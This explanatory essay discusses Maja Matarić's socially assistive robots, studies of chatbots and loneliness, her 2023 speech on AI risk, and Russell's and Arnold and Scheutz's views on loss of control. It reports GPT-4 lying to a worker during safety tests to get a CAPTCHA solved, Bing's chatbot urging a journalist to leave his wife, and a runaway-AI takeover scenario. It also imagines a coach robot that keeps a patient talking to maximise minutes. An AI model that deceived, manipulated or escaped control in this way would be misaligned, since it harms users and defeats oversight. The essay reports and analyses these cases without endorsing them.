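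Even a useful machine can reduce human contact. An automatic spoon may feed a frail person well, but it gives a carer one less reason to sit with them. The Sparrows objected even to robots that clean floors, because a human cleaner is someone to talk to. They also expected economic pressure to turn any saving in labour into less human contact.

Robots may also improve care. *Granny and the robots* describes a man in hospital who spent an hour and a half asking for a urine bottle. His nurse then told his wife not to worry, because the staff would have changed the sheets. A machine he controlled himself would have spared him that. Some of the writers reviewed in *Artificial intelligence for good health* hope that robots will take over routine tasks and give carers more time for meaningful contact.

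Which of these happens depends largely on who decides how to use the time saved. Pareto Boada, Román Maestre and Torras Genís (2021), in *The ethical issues of social assistive robotics*, observe that people commonly see these robots mainly as tools for caregivers. Feil-Seifer and Matarić thought it safe to assume that a robot would not be a person's only carer, but even a well-designed robot can't stop a care home from cutting visits. Matarić's phrase "they'll be told" raises the same problem, because a manager, an insurer or a busy relative does the telling. This objection applies less to her robot coaches than to a feeding machine, because the coaches often provide hours of encouragement that no person was going to give.

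Researchers have begun to test how artificial companions affect loneliness, mostly using chatbots. In 2025 Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues published *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In their experiments, talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos. In a week-long study, the chatbot continued to relieve loneliness.

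Fang and colleagues ran a longer trial, reported the same year in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT in one of nine ways for four weeks. Participants either typed or spoke with a neutral or engaging chatbot voice, and discussed personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. The voices at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. In every version, people who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable with other people.

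This doesn't establish that chatbots isolate people, because Fang and colleagues randomised the kind of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use. Lonely people may simply have talked more. Every group also had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been less lonely without one.

A robot coach differs from ChatGPT in ways that ought to help. Its sessions have a purpose and an end, and by Matarić's definition heavier use counts as success only if the user makes progress. The trial's personal conversations are probably the closest match to these sessions, and their effects were small and mixed. But many of the people Matarić wants to help already see few others, and they may be more easily isolated than the trial's participants. If she is right that a robot's physical presence strengthens people's motivation, it probably strengthens their attachment too.

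Her laboratory could test this by recording how much time users spend with other people before, during and after their weeks with a robot. It could also compare a robot that coaches one person with a robot that brings two people together. The current six-week trial uses measures such as words spoken and session length, which can't distinguish a student whom the robot is helping to reconnect with people from one who has come to prefer the robot.

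## What Matarić says about the dangers of AI

When Matarić talks about robots, she mostly warns of harm to the people who use them. She gave a much broader warning on 30 September 2023, when she told the audience at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences induction ceremony that AI put "the future of humanity" at stake. She was one of five speakers, and the Academy, an honorary society, had just elected her. It published the speech in *2116th Stated Meeting* (Matarić, Verghese and colleagues, 2023).

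### The Academy speech

Matarić said that AI has a dark side, like the human intelligence whose products it learned from. She said it had tricked people into believing it was human, hired them to work for it and "tried to destroy a marriage". It could also break into computer security systems and, most worrying to her, was getting better at creating recipes for bioweapons. Two of these examples are easy to recognise. During safety tests of OpenAI's GPT-4, the model told an online worker that it was visually impaired to get the worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. Matarić added that AI did all these things in response to human questions and requests.

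She then listed three concerns that experts have. The first was "runaway AI", which is close to what others call AI takeover, in which AI systems would escape human control and dominate or destroy humanity. If people are to AI as animals are to people, she said, "it is not looking good for humanity as AI rapidly outpaces us." The second was AI "in bad hands", because people who want to cause large-scale destruction can also use a tool that is available to everyone. The third was AI in the market economy, where it may replace many jobs. She was surprised that most of these are knowledge and creative jobs, since industrialisation had mainly eliminated physical work.

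Matarić attributed these concerns to experts, and her sentence about animals begins with "if", so it would be wrong to quote her as predicting a takeover. But she did not distance herself from the idea. She said in her own voice that people had created something they don't understand and can't predict, and that it could become "a monster if mistreated and abused". She called AI an "existential dilemma", and not the first that humanity has brought on itself. She didn't name the earlier one, but climate change is a fair guess, since she urged people to set denial aside and a climate scientist was speaking at the same ceremony. She also said she was optimistic, because people are creative, wise and caring when they want to be. She clearly thinks the danger deserves attention, but she gave no probability, date or account of how AI would escape control.

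She did not say what governments should do either. She said that bringing up AI is everyone's job and asked whether people would have the strength to say "no" even when "yes" is easier. Saying "no" could mean anything from declining to use a product to banning it. Matarić has had some involvement in research policy, having sat on the council of the Computing Community Consortium, an American group that promotes computing research, from 2016 to 2019 and co-written two white papers on AI and robotics (Computing Community Consortium, 2025). But she took no position on regulating AI, either in the speech or in her interviews with Wessling and Communications of the ACM.

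She has also taken part in discussions of fictional robot uprisings. In February 2021 she joined a panel, announced in UCLA Library's *Robot is 100!*, marking the centenary of *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's play in which manufactured workers rise up and kill almost everyone. In June 2023 the "doomsday robots" of popular culture were a topic on Possible's *Socially assistive robots with Maja Mataric*, a podcast episode with Reid Hoffman and Aria Finger. Neither appearance is evidence that she expects an uprising. Her choice of *WALL·E* as her favourite film about AI, in AI Matters' *Getting to Know Maja Mataric* (2017), isn't evidence of that either. The film's villain is a ship's autopilot that refuses to give control back to the captain, but she praised its hero, a robot with "all the best of our qualities and none of the worst".

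### Haste, markets and dehumanisation

Matarić has described more specific dangers in interviews about her own field. In June 2024 she told Wessling that companies could learn from the slower pace of universities. "If you're in a race, chances are you're going to compromise some values," she said. She was talking about companies that want to sell robots, and did not extend the point to the competition to build the most capable AI. Her point seems to apply there at least as well, since a company that stops to test its model may lose customers to one that doesn't.

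Going slowly can also hurt patients, as Matarić knows. When Embodied was preparing to test its first robot with consumers, she told Chaffee (2017), in *A future with robots as companions could be closer than you think*, that she wanted to take robots out of the laboratory. Her users had special needs, she said, "and the sooner we can help them, the better." Both this remark and her later advice to go slowly are reasonable, and which should guide a company depends on what researchers know about its robot. Each month of delay deprives patients of a month of help if the robot works, but when nobody knows whether it does, a month of testing may deprive them of nothing and could spare them harm. Researchers don't yet know whether most of these robots work, so her later advice is the better guide for now.

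Matarić blames companies' neglect of groups such as children with cerebral palsy on commercial incentives, which she told Wessling are "often misaligned with the populations we'd like to serve". She told Communications of the ACM that public funders have not made up for this. The National Science Foundation tries but has a "tiny budget", the Department of Defense has a different mission, and the National Institutes of Health, which does fund her, very rarely pays for technologies for health interventions. This problem needs a different remedy from most dangers of AI, since stricter safety rules would not help children who have no robots because nobody will pay to develop them.

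In August 2025 Matarić raised a further concern on ACM ByteCast, "the dehumanization of AI interactions". The episode's summary gives the phrase without her reasons. It could mean, for example, that machines treat people coldly or that people become colder through dealing with machines. A year earlier she had told Wessling that socially assistive robotics "does not dehumanize because it helps people to do more". She was contrasting her robots with automation then, and the summary doesn't show whether she had the same contrast in mind in 2025.

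### Does a robot coach replace anyone?

Matarić answers the fear that robots will replace people mainly by distinguishing augmentation from automation. Automation does the work in a person's place, while augmentation helps a person do more for themselves. She developed the idea in 2017, in an essay for the journal Science Robotics and in a talk that, according to the abstract published by AAAS, would briefly discuss the future of work. A factory robot that welds car doors does a welder's job, but a robot that coaches a stroke patient has to let her move her own arm, because she can't recover by having a machine exercise for her.

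Matarić told Medrano that people who see her work as part of a story about robots replacing humans are missing the nuances. Robots can support overtaxed caregivers and offer a structure and reliability that people cannot, but her field never aimed at "replacing human care with machines".

This is right about the patient, whom the robot augments, but a robot that takes over the hours of watching and encouraging in constraint-induced therapy also automates part of the therapist's job. Feil-Seifer and Matarić themselves wrote in 2011 about automating supervision and coaching.

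Whether the therapist then loses her job depends largely on how many patients are waiting. Suppose a clinic has four therapists who can each supervise one patient at a time, and robots let each of them supervise four. If the clinic has a long waiting list, it can keep all four therapists and treat sixteen patients at once instead of four. If it has no waiting list, or its owners want to cut costs, it can keep treating four patients and dismiss three therapists.

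Matarić has the first case in mind. She told Chaffee that a robot can be a "force multiplier for human care" where care is lacking, and told Science Update in the same year that she wants machines to help people "when they don't have human help and care". Given the care gap, this is a reasonable assumption about much of stroke and dementia care today. But it is an assumption about staffing and budgets, and a robot's design can't make an employer use it only where human care is lacking.

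Even if every therapist keeps her job, patients may get less human contact, as the workshop paper *Using Robots to Augment (not Replace) People in Therapeutic Settings* (2011) warned. In the clinic with the waiting list, each patient now shares a therapist with three others.

Matarić's account of the job market in 2023 weakens her answer further. She said that AI was on course to replace knowledge and creative work, and that robotics would reach physical work later. Coaching is mostly talking, which makes it closer than lifting or bathing to the work she expected AI to replace first. An employer might therefore keep the aides who lift patients and cut the hours of the staff who encourage them. "Augmentation" accurately describes what her robots do for their users. To protect carers as well, she would need a rule about how employers use the robots, such as one that bars clinics from using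 them to reduce staff hours.

### Everyday harms and loss of control

Some researchers in human–robot interaction, the study of how people and robots communicate and affect each other, think that fears of takeover focus attention on the wrong problems. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* (2017), argued that ethics should involve anticipating what robots will do to people, but not through "the nightmares of civilization's takeover". They saw these as wild projections of human vices and desires onto machines, and wanted researchers to study the less dramatic effects of living with robots long-term.

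Arnold and Scheutz gave the example of a household robot that plays a hand-clapping game with a child. The game speeds up, the child makes a mistake and pushes the robot in frustration, and a parent angrily yanks the child away. The robot detects that the child is upset, puts a game on its chest screen and invites the child to sit in its warm lap. The robot has done what its designers intended, but it has also come between a parent and a child who might otherwise have made up. They also asked whose interests a robot should serve if the patient's wishes conflict with those of the relatives or medical provider who bought it.

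Roboticists have some reason to be impatient with talk of machines taking over, because reporting on the subject has been sensational. In Robohub's *Does AI pose a threat to society?*, a speaker in a debate recalled that a journalist had called in 2009 about a meeting on robot ethics. The two agreed that it was a rather dull story about scientists behaving responsibly. The newspaper ran the headline "Scientists fear revolt of killer robots", and the speaker spent the next couple of days on the radio explaining that scientists had no such fear.

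Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks loss of control is a serious danger, but he too rejects the killer-robot story. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, he called the idea that machines will spontaneously turn evil "just silly". He worries that AI may become extremely good at achieving something other than what people want. He compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, which would probably have regrets if they had accidentally created humans. Matarić's remark about animals follows the same reasoning. People have endangered gorillas mostly by pursuing their own ends, such as clearing forest for farms, rather than out of hatred. Russell's argument doesn't depend on machines having human vices, so Arnold and Scheutz's complaint about projecting those vices onto machines doesn't apply to it.

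The comparison with gorillas is imperfect because people design AI, whereas gorillas could not influence what humans would want. Russell hopes to make use of that difference. According to Freethink, he thinks programming machines to maximise a fixed objective is a mistake. He would build them to defer to humans about values and to treat their own knowledge as incomplete. A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to check with them before it does something drastic.

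A robot coach could go wrong in a way that would worry both Russell and his critics. Suppose a company programs one to maximise minutes of conversation, because minutes are easy to count. The robot might learn to keep a lonely patient talking when she should be practising with her weak arm or phoning her sister. It would then be pursuing the wrong objective, as Russell fears, although in this case her family could unplug it. She would also become more interested in the robot than in other people, as Arnold and Scheutz warned.

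Russell's remedy is also harder to apply to a coach than it appears. Matarić's robots are meant to persuade people to exercise when they don't feel like it, so a robot that always deferred to a patient's momentary wishes would be useless. It has to give some weight to her wish to recover. Arnold and Scheutz described a similar design, a vehicle for children in therapy that automatically steers away from obstacles. It overrides what the child is doing to help the child learn to steer, and the child can understand how it works.

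The two sides therefore have compatible accounts of what can go wrong, but they disagree about which problem deserves attention first, and how soon. Russell worried about artificial general intelligence, meaning future AI with human-level ability in all areas, and wanted a solution before it arrived. He did not think early generative AI tools necessarily posed a significant threat to humanity. Arnold and Scheutz wanted to prepare for what social robots would plausibly do in homes and clinics.

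A clinic can withdraw a bad robot, but people might not be able to take back control from a machine more capable than they are. This is a strong reason to start work on control early, even if a takeover seems unlikely. Everyday harms still need attention, and they call for different research, such as following families and their robots for months. The evidence has also changed since Arnold and Scheutz wrote. The model that lied to an online worker was carrying out a task people had set it, so it had not escaped anyone's control, but it chose deception as a means to an end. That makes Russell's concern harder to dismiss as a projection of human vices.

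Matarić has not said which problem should come first. Her research is about everyday effects, and in the speech she named runaway AI alongside misuse and job losses. She seems to differ from Russell about where the danger comes from. She says that AI could become a monster "if mistreated and abused", which implies that the fault would lie in how people treat it. In Russell's account, people who treat a machine well and mean no harm could still cause a catastrophe by giving it the wrong objective.
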